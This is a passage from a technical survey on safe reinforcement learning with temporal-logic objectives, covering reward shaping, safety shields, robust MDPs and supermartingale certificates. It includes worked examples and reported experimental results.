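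The learned action values do change, because the learner now estimates Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), where Q* is the true optimal value. The agent must add the potential back before it compares actions. Suppose a recommended action has a true value of 3 and a potential of 1, and a discouraged action has a true value of 4 and a potential of −1. The learned values are 2 and 5, and adding the potentials gives 3 and 4, so the agent correctly chooses the discouraged action. If all learned values start at zero, the sums at the beginning are 1 and −1, and the agent tries the recommended action first. (The best action a′ is unknown during training, so the program uses its current estimate.)

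Jiang and colleagues compared three learners: R-learning, a standard algorithm for average rewards; R-learning with shaping; and R-learning with a shield that blocked actions that went against the advice. They report learning curves rather than final scores.

In the area-sweeping tests, a robot moves up to three cells per step and earns rewards for cleaning. The first piece of advice it received was to stay in the kitchen. When only the kitchen needed cleaning, the shielded robot did well from the start and the shaped one soon caught up, and both did far better than plain learning. When the researchers also put dirt in parts of the corridor, the shielded robot again did better at first, but it never discovered the dirt outside the kitchen. The shaped robot learned to sweep the corridor too.

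The second piece of advice was to keep a human in view, since dirt appeared at the human's position with probability 0.2 at each step. When this was the only source of dirt, the shield was clearly best. The other two learners kept trying random actions throughout training, and each time they lost sight of the human they lost a lot of reward. When the corridor also needed regular cleaning, the best policy was to stay there and let the human go. The shaped robot could learn this policy, unlike the shielded one, and it did better than plain learning early on.

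The cart-pole test rewards an agent for balancing a pole within 12 degrees of upright while the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre. The researchers did not give the agent a full model, so they approximated the winning region by predicting the cart's next position from its speed. Plain learning failed to keep the cart in range in most trials, but shaping and shielding both helped a lot. When the range in the advice was 2 units instead of 2.4, the shield blocked useful actions, and the agent earned less reward than it did with shaping.

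The last test was a 6-by-6 grid in which the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal cell and then jumps to a random cell. The advice was to move only down or right. On the open grid, the agent learned fastest with the shield. With a wall in the way, the shielded agent could not reach the maximum reward, because getting around the wall from directly above it requires a move the shield blocks. Shaping from the formula did about as well as shaping from a hand-written potential, and both beat plain learning even with the wall.

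In these tests, a shield was the best choice when the advice was right, and shaping was more robust when the advice was wrong. This comparison treats the formula as advice. If staying in the kitchen were a requirement, meeting it would mean losing the reward in the corridor, and the shaped robot would score better because it violated the formula.

### Shields in a known model

To satisfy a safety formula, a learner only has to stay inside the winning region. Every violation happens at a particular step, and a state-action pair in the region never leads to a violation, only to states that also have a permitted action. If a shield allows only these pairs, any learner that starts inside the region satisfies the formula with probability one, even in its first episode and however badly it chooses among the permitted actions.

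Such a strict shield can make the rest of the task impossible. In the seven-state example, action a at s0 risks the hazard and action b does not. A shield for □¬h therefore blocks a, leaving only b, which fails □◇g with certainty. To satisfy the whole formula with probability 0.8, the agent has to accept a 0.2 risk of the hazard.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) allows a limited risk of violation. The designer sets a total ε and divides it into allowances ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … for the individual steps. If the transition probabilities are known, a program first computes a backup policy that makes a violation as unlikely as possible. At step t, the shield computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the backup policy forever. If this probability is below εₜ, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. An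 allowance of 0.25 at the first step would permit action a at s0. Other versions estimate the probabilities from experience, and the next section discusses shields for uncertain models.

Their theorem states that if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε and the allowances add up to at most ε, the shielded agent violates the formula with probability at most ε. As stated, the bound can be too low by almost a factor of two. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each of ten steps has an allowance of 0.01. The first action is forced and causes a violation with probability 0.09. Otherwise it leads to a room where, at each remaining step, the agent can either wait safely or gamble with a 0.009 risk of violation. The backup policy would wait, so its risk is 0.09 and the theorem's conditions hold. But the shield permits the gamble at all nine remaining steps, and an agent that always gambles violates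 the formula with probability 1 − 0.91 · 0.991⁹ ≈ 0.16.

A correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances. In any violating run, the backup policy acts after the last step at which the shield allowed the learner's own action, and the probability of a violation after such a step is below that step's allowance. If the shield never allowed the learner's own action, the backup policy's initial risk covers the run. When the agent starts inside the almost-sure winning region of the safety formula, the initial risk is zero and the theorem holds as stated.

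In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli use a running budget because equal allowances are too cautious. After each step, they subtract only that step's immediate risk and adjust the remainder to account for the agent's survival. This also fixes the example, because the forced action uses up most of the budget and the shield then permits only one gamble, for a total risk of 0.098.

They compared this shield with ProbShield, an earlier method that also needs the exact probabilities and lets the agent divide its remaining risk among the possible next states.

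| Environment | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| Colour Bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

In Media Streaming, for instance, an agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty for 40 steps and receives a penalty of 1 each time it chooses the fast refill. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four environments. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger action space, which makes learning harder. Each method fell short of the requirement once, by no more than one standard error. Since the model is known, a model checker could have determined exactly whether the requirement was met in these two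 cases.

### Why staying inside is not enough for recurrence

An agent can stay inside the region and still fail a recur task, as in the earlier example of waiting at s1 forever. To succeed, it must keep taking accepting transitions, which mark the accepting end components in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025). A potential like that of Jiang and colleagues would not make a waiting agent move on, because it is constant inside the region, so all differences there are zero.

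To solve this problem, the shield counts the steps since the last accepting visit, in addition to blocking every action that may lead out of the winning region. When the count reaches a limit, say 100, the stored winning policy takes over until the next accepting visit, then the learner resumes control. The stored policy reaches an accepting state with probability one from every state in the region, so the visits never stop. Between visits, the learner can pursue another goal, such as saving energy.

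The counter is unnecessary if the learner always gives each permitted action at least some fixed positive probability. The earlier argument about repeated chances then applies, so the agent visits accepting states infinitely often with probability one.

### Denser rewards from the automaton

When the winning region is unknown, the automaton can still provide intermediate rewards. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, start from the method that ends a run with probability 1 − ζ after each accepting transition. Originally, the agent earned 1 only if the run ended this way. Now it earns 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. Each such transition has the same chance of ending the run, so

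Pr(run ends in t) = (1 − ζ) · E[number of accepting transitions],

where t is the added end state. The two rewards differ only by a constant factor and rank all policies in the same way. In the seven-state example with ζ = 0.9, playing a and then always c has an expected total of 8, playing d instead of c gives 3.79, and b gives 1. Multiplied by 0.1, these are the values 0.8, 0.379 and 0.1 from the previous section.

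At ζ = 0.9999, where the original reward almost never came within an 80-step episode, the new reward can total about 80. But a policy that succeeds with certainty has a true value of 10,000, so an 80-step episode yields only a small part of that. Failing runs still collect rewards, so the scaled value remains an upper bound on the probability of the Büchi objective.

Hahn and colleagues also show that the learner can drop the random ending and multiply the reward by ζ after each accepting transition. This amounts to the method of Bozkurt and colleagues without its second discount, so the problem with loops returns.

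Even this reward is zero until the agent first reaches an accepting state. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) rewards progress towards that state. Its method, CyclER, lists all direct routes through the automaton from the initial state to an accepting state, and from each accepting state to the next. On a route with k transitions, the agent earns 1/k for each new transition. After an episode, CyclER totals the rewards for each route and keeps those from the route with the highest total.

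In one environment, the agent has to visit a red, a green and a yellow region repeatedly and avoid a blue one. Suppose it has visited red and then green. It would earn nothing on a route that requires all three colours at once, ½ on one that requires red and then the other two together, and ⅔ on the route red, green, yellow, so the program uses that last route. The agent can earn the reward for each transition only once between accepting visits, so it can't collect more by going back and forth. If distances to the regions are available, the program can also reward steps that bring the agent closer to the next transition.

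Shah and colleagues tested this in continuous environments where a second reward, such as one for entering bonus areas, could distract the agent from satisfying the formula. The table shows the average number of accepting visits per run.

| Environment | CyclER | Reward for accepting visits only | Same, without the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Robot visiting four zones | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
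| Robot pressing two buttons | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Two other shaping methods, which score how close a whole run comes to satisfying the formula, produced no accepting visits in either robot task. CyclER also needs a suitable weight for the formula's reward. In the first environment, the agent made no accepting visits at a weight of 100 and about two at a weight of 300.

Under stated assumptions, Shah and colleagues prove that a policy maximising the new reward has a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. The reward of any other policy is hard to interpret, because a run that visits red and green and then enters the blue region still earns ⅔. Two accepting visits in a finite run also do not show that the visits will continue. For a formula like ◇□x, the automaton has almost no intermediate steps to reward, and CyclER offers no advantage unless the agent can measure how close it is to x.

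Goodall and Belardinelli used a similar idea to speed up the training of their backup policy when the model is unknown. Their automaton tracks progress towards a violation, and the shaping term changes the cost that the policy is trained to minimise. They compared two potentials for automaton states. One came from value iteration and rose as a violation came closer. The other, inspired by CyclER, was the length of the shortest path back to the automaton's initial state. The test combined a grid of 225 cells with an automaton of 22 states, giving 4,950 product states.

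The potential from value iteration made learning slightly less stable and led to a worse final policy, while the path-based potential improved stability and led to the optimal policy. The difference was larger in another learner that subtracted a weighted penalty for violations. There, the value-iteration potential led to a perfectly cautious policy that earned no reward, while the path-based potential improved both safety and reward. The evidence is learning curves from a single environment.

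The theorem that shaping preserves the optimum describes the exact optimum, not the result of finite training, so a worse final policy does not contradict it. The theorem also does not strictly apply to RECREG's backup policy, whose learning rule has no discount before a violation, whereas the shaping term γv(q′) − v(q) contains one. The shaping terms therefore do not cancel, and each step spent in an automaton state with potential v changes the total cost by −(1 − γ)v. This happens with both potentials, so it does not explain why one did better.

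### A lower bound from a dense reward

The lower bound from *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced earlier, comes from a shaped reward and covers tasks with a fixed time limit. A tree describes each task. Its leaves are simple formulas, and its inner nodes combine them in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. Each run has a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the task and negative if the run violates it. The size of the score is the margin, such as the distance by which a robot clears an obstacle.

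The potential at each step is the robustness of the run so far, and the agent's main reward is the discounted change in this potential. The agent also receives a penalty for every step that violates an "always" formula, because the robustness score may stop changing after the first violation. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving a score U, which combines the discounted final robustness and the penalties, plus a constant that depends only on the starting state.

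Since violating runs score at most 0 and satisfying runs at most U*,

E[U] ≤ U* · Pr(φ) + 0 · (1 − Pr(φ)),

and dividing by U* gives the earlier bound, E[U]/U*.

The two sides are equal only if every successful run scores U* and every failing run scores 0. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, its successful runs all score half of U*, and its failing runs all score −2U*. The bound is then 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, far below the true success rate of 0.9. With larger penalties it can be negative. The user must also know U* or an upper limit for it. Dividing by the best score seen in training could produce a false bound, because that score may be lower than U*.

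The bound is more useful in deterministic environments. If the agent has finitely many actions and almost every starting state allows a run with a positive score, every policy that maximises the expected return satisfies the task with probability one. Such a policy picks the best run from each starting state, and that run has a positive score.

The dense reward can produce good policies even where the bound is loose. The experiments compared several rewards over 20 training runs of two million steps each. The full method also trains the agent on parts of the tree before training it on the whole task. The table gives the share of test episodes that satisfied the task.

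| Task | Full method | Robustness reward without subtasks | Reward from an LDBA | Reward only on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order, grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Patrol, grid | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Reach and avoid, grid | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Reach and avoid, continuous | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Agents rewarded only on success nearly always failed on tasks with several stages. A dense robustness reward was enough for the sequence and patrol tasks, but in the continuous reach-avoid task the agent also needed the subtasks. The patrol repeats its route a fixed number of times, so it can be confirmed from a finite run, unlike □◇g.

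### Training on one reward and certifying on another

The proof for the entry reward does not depend on how the agent found its policy. A designer can therefore train on whatever reward works best and use the entry reward only for the certificate:

1. Compute the winning region W and its stored policy offline.
2. Train the agent on a dense reward.
3. Freeze the policy and ignore all shaping rewards.
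4. Determine how often the policy enters W, with a model checker or with fresh test runs.
5. Deploy the policy together with the switch to the stored policy.

For step 2, the offline search provides the graph needed for a simple potential. Let n be the number of product states and k the length of the shortest path from x to W. The designer can set Φ(x) = 1 − k/n while the episode continues and 0 when it ends. The agent then gains credit as it approaches W and loses it if it fails. It also loses the credit when it enters W, because the episode ends there, but the reward of 1 makes up for the loss. The graph doesn't include probabilities, so a short path may be dangerous, and this potential can steer the agent the wrong way at first.

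A poor potential can waste training time, but it cannot produce a false certificate, because step 4 does not use the training return. Rewards that may change which policy is optimal, such as CyclER's or a robustness score, cannot produce one either, though a misleading reward leads to a low bound in the test. The same holds for the optimistic reward that Bouton and colleagues use in POMDPs, provided step 4 uses a sound belief-based reward.

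If a shield was active during training, the policy and the shield must be tested and deployed together, because the policy can come to depend on the shield. For example, the policy may propose a dangerous action that the shield always replaces.

The stored policy guarantees that the formula holds after entry, but it may waste energy or time because it accounts for neither. In a fully observed MDP, the shield with a visit counter can replace it. The learner then keeps most of the control inside W, and the lower bound stays the same because the formula still holds with probability one after entry.

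## What remains of the guarantee when the model is uncertain

The lower bound depends on the model through the winning region W and the probability of entering it. W and its stored policy depend only on which transitions are possible, an advantage that *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) also points out. The probability of entering W depends on how likely those transitions are.

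If the model lists the right transitions but gives them the wrong probabilities, the error in the computed entry probability is bounded. Suppose that at each state the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones sum to at most η, and that a run takes at most L steps on average to reach either W or a state with no path to W. Then the computed entry probability is off by at most ηL/2. In the seven-state example, if the true probability that action a leads to s5 is 0.75 rather than the model's 0.8, then η = 0.1 and L = 1, so the certificate of 0.8 is too high by 0.05.

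A transition missing from the model can destroy the guarantee. Suppose the stored policy has an unmodelled 0.001 chance at each step of leaving W for the hazard. Of the runs that enter W, about 90 per cent are still there after 100 steps, 37 per cent after 1,000 and fewer than one in 20,000 after 10,000. Every run eventually leaves with probability 1, so the true satisfaction probability is zero, while the certified bound is still 0.8. A weaker guarantee is possible for a mission of fixed length. If a designer knows that the chance of leaving W is at most 0.001 per step, the agent enters W and stays there for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.8 · 0.905 ≈ 0.72.

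Adding every doubtful transition to the model is not always safe. An extra transition into the hazard can only shrink W, but one that helps the agent can enlarge it. For example, if the agent can never leave s5 but the model contains a transition from s5 to s1, the search puts s5 in W and the agent waits there forever. The search therefore needs two lists, one of transitions that may occur and one of transitions that certainly have positive probability. It should use the first to check that an action cannot leave a set, and the second to look for a path to an accepting state.

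### What samples can prove about a fixed policy

Akshay and colleagues ask whether samples alone can show that a fixed policy reaches a target set with probability one. In the present setting, the target could be W for a trained policy or the accepting states for the stored policy.

The proof they look for is a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state whose expected decrease at each step proves that a property holds with probability one. For reach tasks, the function gives each state a rank H(s) ≥ 0, and at every state outside the target

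E[H(s′)] ≤ H(s) − ε

for some fixed ε > 0, where s′ is the next state. A rank cannot fall below zero, so the agent cannot stay outside the target forever. The expected number of steps to the target is always a valid rank, with ε = 1. If the agent plays c in the seven-state example and the target is s4, the ranks are H(s4) = 0, H(s1) = 1 and H(s5) = 3. From s5, the next rank is 3 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 2.

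The inequality must hold at every state of the model, so a single dead end rules out a certificate. To certify action c, a designer must first remove h from the model, which requires knowing that c never leads to h.

Akshay and colleagues prove that no number of samples calculated only from the size of the MDP and the accepted risk of error is always enough. Their example has a start state q₀, a middle state q₁ and a target q₂. From q₁, the agent moves to the target with a small probability ρ and otherwise stays where it is. Until the sampler sees that move, the data look the same as if q₁ were a dead end. The same obstacle rules out PAC learning of policies, as in the background section's two small worlds, but here the policy is already fixed.

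The example proves the theorem for checking a given certificate, because the ranks 2, 1 and 0 for q₀, q₁ and q₂ are valid for every ρ > 0 but invalid for ρ = 0, and the samples may not be enough to distinguish the two cases. The proof has a gap for learning a certificate, since a program that always outputs 2, 1 and 0 would be right without any samples. Another pair of worlds shows that the theorem still holds. In one, x can reach the target only through y, and in the other, y can reach it only through x. All moves are rare in both. A valid certificate needs H(x) > H(y) in the first world and H(y) > H(x) in the second, so a learner that has seen no moves cannot tell which inequality is needed.

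The theorem applies when the number of samples is fixed in advance. If every state can reach the target, a tester can instead keep sampling until the inequality holds for all transition probabilities consistent with the data. The resulting certificate is valid at the chosen confidence, provided the tester corrects for repeated checks. This method does not work when there is a dead end to avoid, because no finite number of samples can show that a transition never happens.

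### The price of a known minimum probability

Akshay and colleagues restore the guarantee by assuming a known lower bound p_min on the positive transition probabilities. Let D be the greatest distance from any state to the target, counted in transitions along a shortest path. From any state, the agent reaches the target within D steps with probability at least p_min^D, so it needs at most D/p_min^D steps on average.

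The learner estimates the transition probabilities and computes the ranks on the estimated model. Let η now be the total error over all states, actions and next states, and let B be the largest rank (not the set of accepting states, as elsewhere). The errors can raise the expected next rank by at most Bη. On the estimated model the rank falls by 1, so on the true model it falls by at least 1 − Bη. The certificate therefore carries over if

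η < 1/B.

Suppose the estimated probability of leaving s5 is 0.5 and the true one is 0.4. Then η = 0.2 and B = 3, so the condition holds and guarantees a decrease of 0.4, while the actual decrease at s5 is 0.8. If the true probability is 0.1, then η = 0.8 and the condition fails, but the rank still falls by 0.2. These ranks are valid for every positive probability of leaving s5.

Together, the two results imply that an error below (p_min/2)^D/D is always small enough. With p_min = 0.1, this bound is about 4 in 100,000 for a target three steps away and about 1 in 10¹⁴ for a target ten steps away. The required number of samples therefore grows exponentially with D. The learner does not know D either, and can only assume that it is at most the number of states minus one. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this exponential growth is necessary.

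Choosing other ranks would not relax the transfer condition. If a rank falls by at least ε at each step, its largest value is at least ε times the longest expected time to the target, so using the expected time as the rank already gives the best ratio of ε to largest value. On the earlier ten-state chain, where half of all steps send the agent back to the first state, the agent takes 2,046 steps on average to get past the end, so η must be below 1/2,046.

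Akshay and colleagues tested the condition on seven models. In the table, a negative guaranteed decrease means the condition fails, and a positive actual decrease means the certificate is valid.

| Model | Error η | Largest rank B | Guaranteed decrease | Smallest actual decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle, one forward probability 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
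| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Five states without cycles | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 3-by-3 grid | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Six-state chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The certificate was valid in all seven models, although the condition failed in three. The condition multiplies the total error by the largest rank in the model, so a single rare transition can make it fail. At each state, however, only the local error and the ranks of the possible next states matter. A tester who has an error limit for each state could check the inequality state by state and avoid much of this unnecessary strictness.

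The experiment tests only the transfer condition, not the whole learning method. Akshay and colleagues drew no samples and instead created each "true" model by slightly changing the "learned" one. Seven such changes cannot show how often a certificate from real data would hold.

### A value function as a certificate

Reinforcement learning already estimates a value function over states. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, this function is a certificate when the policy satisfies its formula with probability one.

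The recur task is the simplest case. Let T be the set of accepting states. The agent follows a fixed policy and receives a reward of 1 at every step in T. With discount γ, its value V(s) is at most 1/(1 − γ). The certificate is the shortfall from this maximum:

w(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s).

Abate and colleagues write W for this function, but here W is the winning region. Outside T the agent earns nothing, so V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)], and therefore

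E[w(s′)] = w(s) − (1 − γ) · E[V(s′)].

The certificate w thus falls on average at every state outside T from which the agent can still expect a reward. If the agent needs at most L steps on average to reach T, the average decrease is at least (1 − γ)γ^(L−1). Since w is never negative, the agent must reach T. The certificate may rise when the agent leaves T, but the same argument then applies again, so the agent returns to T infinitely often with probability one.

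In the seven-state example with γ = 0.9, always playing c gives these numbers:

| State | V | w | Expected next w | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s5 | 3.88 | 6.12 | 5.69 | 0.43 |
| s1 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.53 |
| s4 (accepting) | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.26 | none needed |

From s5, the agent needs three steps on average to reach s4, so the formula guarantees a decrease of only 0.081. The actual decrease is five times as large. If the agent plays d instead, it can reach h, where V = 0 and w stays at 10 forever. The certificate does not decrease there, so the check fails.

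This is the same reward per accepting visit that produced a wrong ranking of policies in an earlier example. Here the program checks the inequality at every state that a single policy can reach, rather than comparing totals. If the inequality holds at all of them, the proof is valid however the function was obtained, even if nobody has verified the theorem's assumptions about hitting times.

For general formulas, Abate and colleagues use a deterministic Streett automaton. Its acceptance condition consists of pairs of sets, and a run that visits the first set of a pair infinitely often must also visit the second infinitely often. One version of their reward is given for visiting the second set and for entering a part of the product where the agent will never visit either set again, so it requires knowing those parts. Another version requires only the formula. It rewards visits to the second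 set, penalises visits to the first that are not in the second, and discounts only at those steps. With an LDBA, the recur case is enough.

"Sound Reward Shaping from Almost-Sure Winning Regions" tested both versions on a slippery 20-by-20 grid with walls, holes and five marked zones. A move succeeds with probability ⅔ and otherwise goes to one side. For each of eight tasks, the paper took one policy that satisfies the formula with probability one and one that does not, computed their value functions exactly, and checked the inequalities at every reachable state. All eight satisfying policies passed and the other eight failed. PRISM independently gave satisfaction probabilities of 1 for the policies that passed and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the rest.

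The experiment used a known model and solved for the values directly, so it confirms the theorem but does not show that the method works with learned values. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1,000, the guaranteed decrease is only about 4 × 10⁻⁷, for a function with values up to 100, and an estimation error larger than this decrease can make the check fail. Abate and colleagues leave open how to diagnose and correct such errors. In an unknown environment, the expected next value also has to be estimated from samples, so the difficulties that Akshay and colleagues describe remain. The check also requires a set of states that the policy never leaves, and a missed transition can make that set wrong.

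### Lower bounds in infinite state spaces

One of the policies that failed the check on the grid has a 0.83 probability of satisfying its task, which is to patrol two zones and avoid the holes. A certificate for probability one cannot provide a guarantee for such a policy. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) extends the method to lower bounds below one.

The certificate consists of a set I of states and a function f ≥ 0 whose expected value does not rise inside I and which is at least 1 outside I. The probability of ever leaving I is then at most f(s0). If the agent also satisfies the Büchi objective with probability one whenever it stays in I, its satisfaction probability is at least 1 − f(s0). In the seven-state example, suppose the agent plays a and then always c, and I contains s0, s5, s1 and s4. Setting f(s0) = 0.2, f(h) = 1 and f = 0 elsewhere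 gives the familiar bound of 0.8. This certificate bounds the probability of leaving a larger set that contains the start, whereas the entry reward measures the probability of reaching a winning region.

The advantage shows in infinite state spaces, where the graph search is not available and exact probabilities can decide which states are winning. Abate and colleagues use a gambler's position on the whole numbers. It rises by one with probability 0.51 and falls by one with probability 0.49, and at zero it stays there. The task is to visit zero infinitely often. From position 10, the true probability is (49/51)¹⁰ ≈ 0.67. For the certificate, they choose a limit y, let I contain all positions below y, and set

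f(x) = (1 − (49/51)^x) / (1 − (49/51)^y).

The distance y − x falls by 0.02 per step on average, which proves that the gambler eventually reaches zero or leaves I. With y = 50 the bound is 0.62, and with y = 100 it is 0.664. The paper proves that such a certificate can give a bound arbitrarily close to the true probability in any state space and exactly equal to it in a finite one.

This certificate has no slack, because the expected value of f stays the same at each step inside I. If the true probability of rising is slightly above 0.51, the proof fails. A designer who knows only that this probability lies between 0.51 and 0.52 can compute f for 0.52. Since f increases with the position, the inequality then holds for the whole range. With y = 50, the bound drops to 0.44, while the true probability it bounds lies between 0.45 and 0.67.

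Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, work with the product of the system and an LDBA, as in the earlier sections. In their running example, the system moves along the real line in random steps between −2 and 1 and stops permanently if it passes 100. The task is to visit the negative half infinitely often, which a run that passes 100 cannot do, so no certificate for probability one exists. Both teams write the certificate as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use a solver to find coefficients that satisfy the inequalities. The solver can search for a control policy at the same time. The method requires a system that polynomials can describe, and a policy may still be good even if the solver finds no certificate of the chosen form.

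Some policies satisfy the specification but have no Streett supermartingale, the usual certificate. For example, a random walk on the integers that steps left or right with equal probability returns to zero infinitely often, but its expected return time is infinite, and a Streett supermartingale exists only if that time is finite. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) defines stronger certificates, the strongest of which exists for every Markov chain that satisfies its specification with probability one. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives proof rules for countably infinite state spaces that are also complete for probability one, and complete up to any chosen error for lower probabilities.

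### Models known only up to sets of probabilities

A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of distributions. An imagined adversary chooses one from the set whenever the agent acts. If a policy satisfies the formula with probability at least p against every adversary, it also does so in the true MDP, provided the true distributions lie in the sets.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build these sets from samples with Clopper–Pearson intervals. Suppose an agent has played a at s0 1,000 times and landed in h 200 times. The 99 per cent interval for the probability of h runs from about 0.168 to 0.235, so the worst-case probability of entering W is 0.765. The loss is moderate and shrinks with more data. (For a whole model, the accepted risk has to be divided among all the intervals, which makes them wider.)

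Suppose the agent has played c at s1 1,000 times and always reached s4. The interval for the probability of reaching s4 runs from about 0.9947 to 1. If nothing else is known, the adversary can send the agent to h with probability 0.0053 at every play, and the worst-case satisfaction probability is zero. More samples reduce the probability the adversary can assign to h, but never to zero.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that either the graph of possible transitions or p_min is known. A tester who knows p_min can rule out unseen transitions once the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min. In the example, 1,000 plays are enough for p_min = 0.01, since 0.9947 is above 0.99. A p_min of 0.001 requires about 5,300 plays.

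Their shield covers avoid tasks and other safety formulas. It first computes, for each product state, an upper limit on the worst-case probability of a violation if the agent is as careful as possible from then on. The agent starts with a risk budget. With every action, it assigns each possible next state a new budget no lower than that state's limit. The shield allows a random choice of actions and budgets if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the sets, does not exceed the current one. With a budget of 0.22 at s0, a shield that uses the observed frequency of 0.2 would allow action a. The robust shield uses 0.235, so the agent may play a only about 94 per cent of the time and must otherwise play b, which carries no risk of reaching h.

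Every policy that follows the shield meets the required safety level against all adversaries. If the computed limits are exact, the shield also allows every safe policy of the robust MDP. For the unknown true MDP, safety holds with the confidence of the intervals, both during and after training. Under the stated assumptions, the reward lost relative to the best safe policy tends to zero as the uncertainty sets shrink. However, the general bound on this loss involves an expected time that can grow exponentially with the number of product states.

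The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield built from observed frequencies alone often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields always met it, and their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true model. For some tasks, no robust shield could be built when there was too little data. The safety figures come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. Even 45 successes out of 45 would support a lower bound of only about 0.94 at 95 per cent confidence, so the evidence for high safety levels comes from the theorem.

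Recur tasks need a robust version of the winning region. If all models in the sets have the same possible transitions and the sets contain their limits, the region and the stored policy are the same for every model. The offline search then needs no change, and only the entry probability requires a worst-case calculation. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) treats the general case, in which the adversary may also switch transitions off. It proves that if the agent can get its worst-case probability of success arbitrarily close to one, some policy makes it exactly one. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) uses the 2025 paper's method as a subroutine to compute exact worst-case probabilities, where earlier work had only approximated them and assumed a fixed set of possible transitions.

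### Uncertain probabilities and hidden states

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden states. It assumes that each set of distributions is a polytope, meaning that it consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions, and that the adversary chooses a distribution separately for each state and action. In practice the unknowns are often linked, as when a robot's wheels slip with the same unknown probability everywhere. Treating them as separate gives the adversary more freedom, so a lower bound remains valid but may be weaker.

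Under these assumptions, a robust POMDP is equivalent to a game. The agent picks an action, and an opponent then picks one of the finitely many corner distributions, possibly at random. Latha and colleagues prove that each model can be translated into the other in polynomial time, so known results about games carry over:

| Question | Robust MDP | Robust POMDP, adversary sees the state | Robust POMDP, adversary sees only observations |
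|---|---|---|---|
| Can an avoid task succeed with probability one? | Linear time | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| Can a reach task succeed with probability one? | Linear time | Exponential time | Open |
| Can □◇B hold with probability one? | Quadratic time | Exponential time | Open |
| Can ◇□C hold with probability one? | Quadratic time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Can □◇B hold with probability at least λ? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

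For a sound reward, the most useful entry is the one for □◇B when the adversary sees the state. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for an ordinary POMDP, so winning supports can still be computed when the probabilities are uncertain. The open cases matter less for a lower bound because an adversary who sees the state can do everything a less informed one can, so a support that wins against the better-informed adversary also wins against the other.

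The reward for a belief needs one more change, because the belief depends on the uncertain probabilities. In the charger example, suppose that ramming damages an intact robot with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. After one ram, the support is {x, d} whatever the exact damage probability, but the probability that the robot is intact could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The sound reward for committing to {x} is the lower limit, 0.4, instead of the earlier ½. If the robot then drives and stays in the corridor, the probability that it is intact lies between 0.25 and 0.43, and the reward falls to 0.25. The planner must also use the worst case when it averages these rewards over future observations, since the probabilities of those observations are uncertain too.
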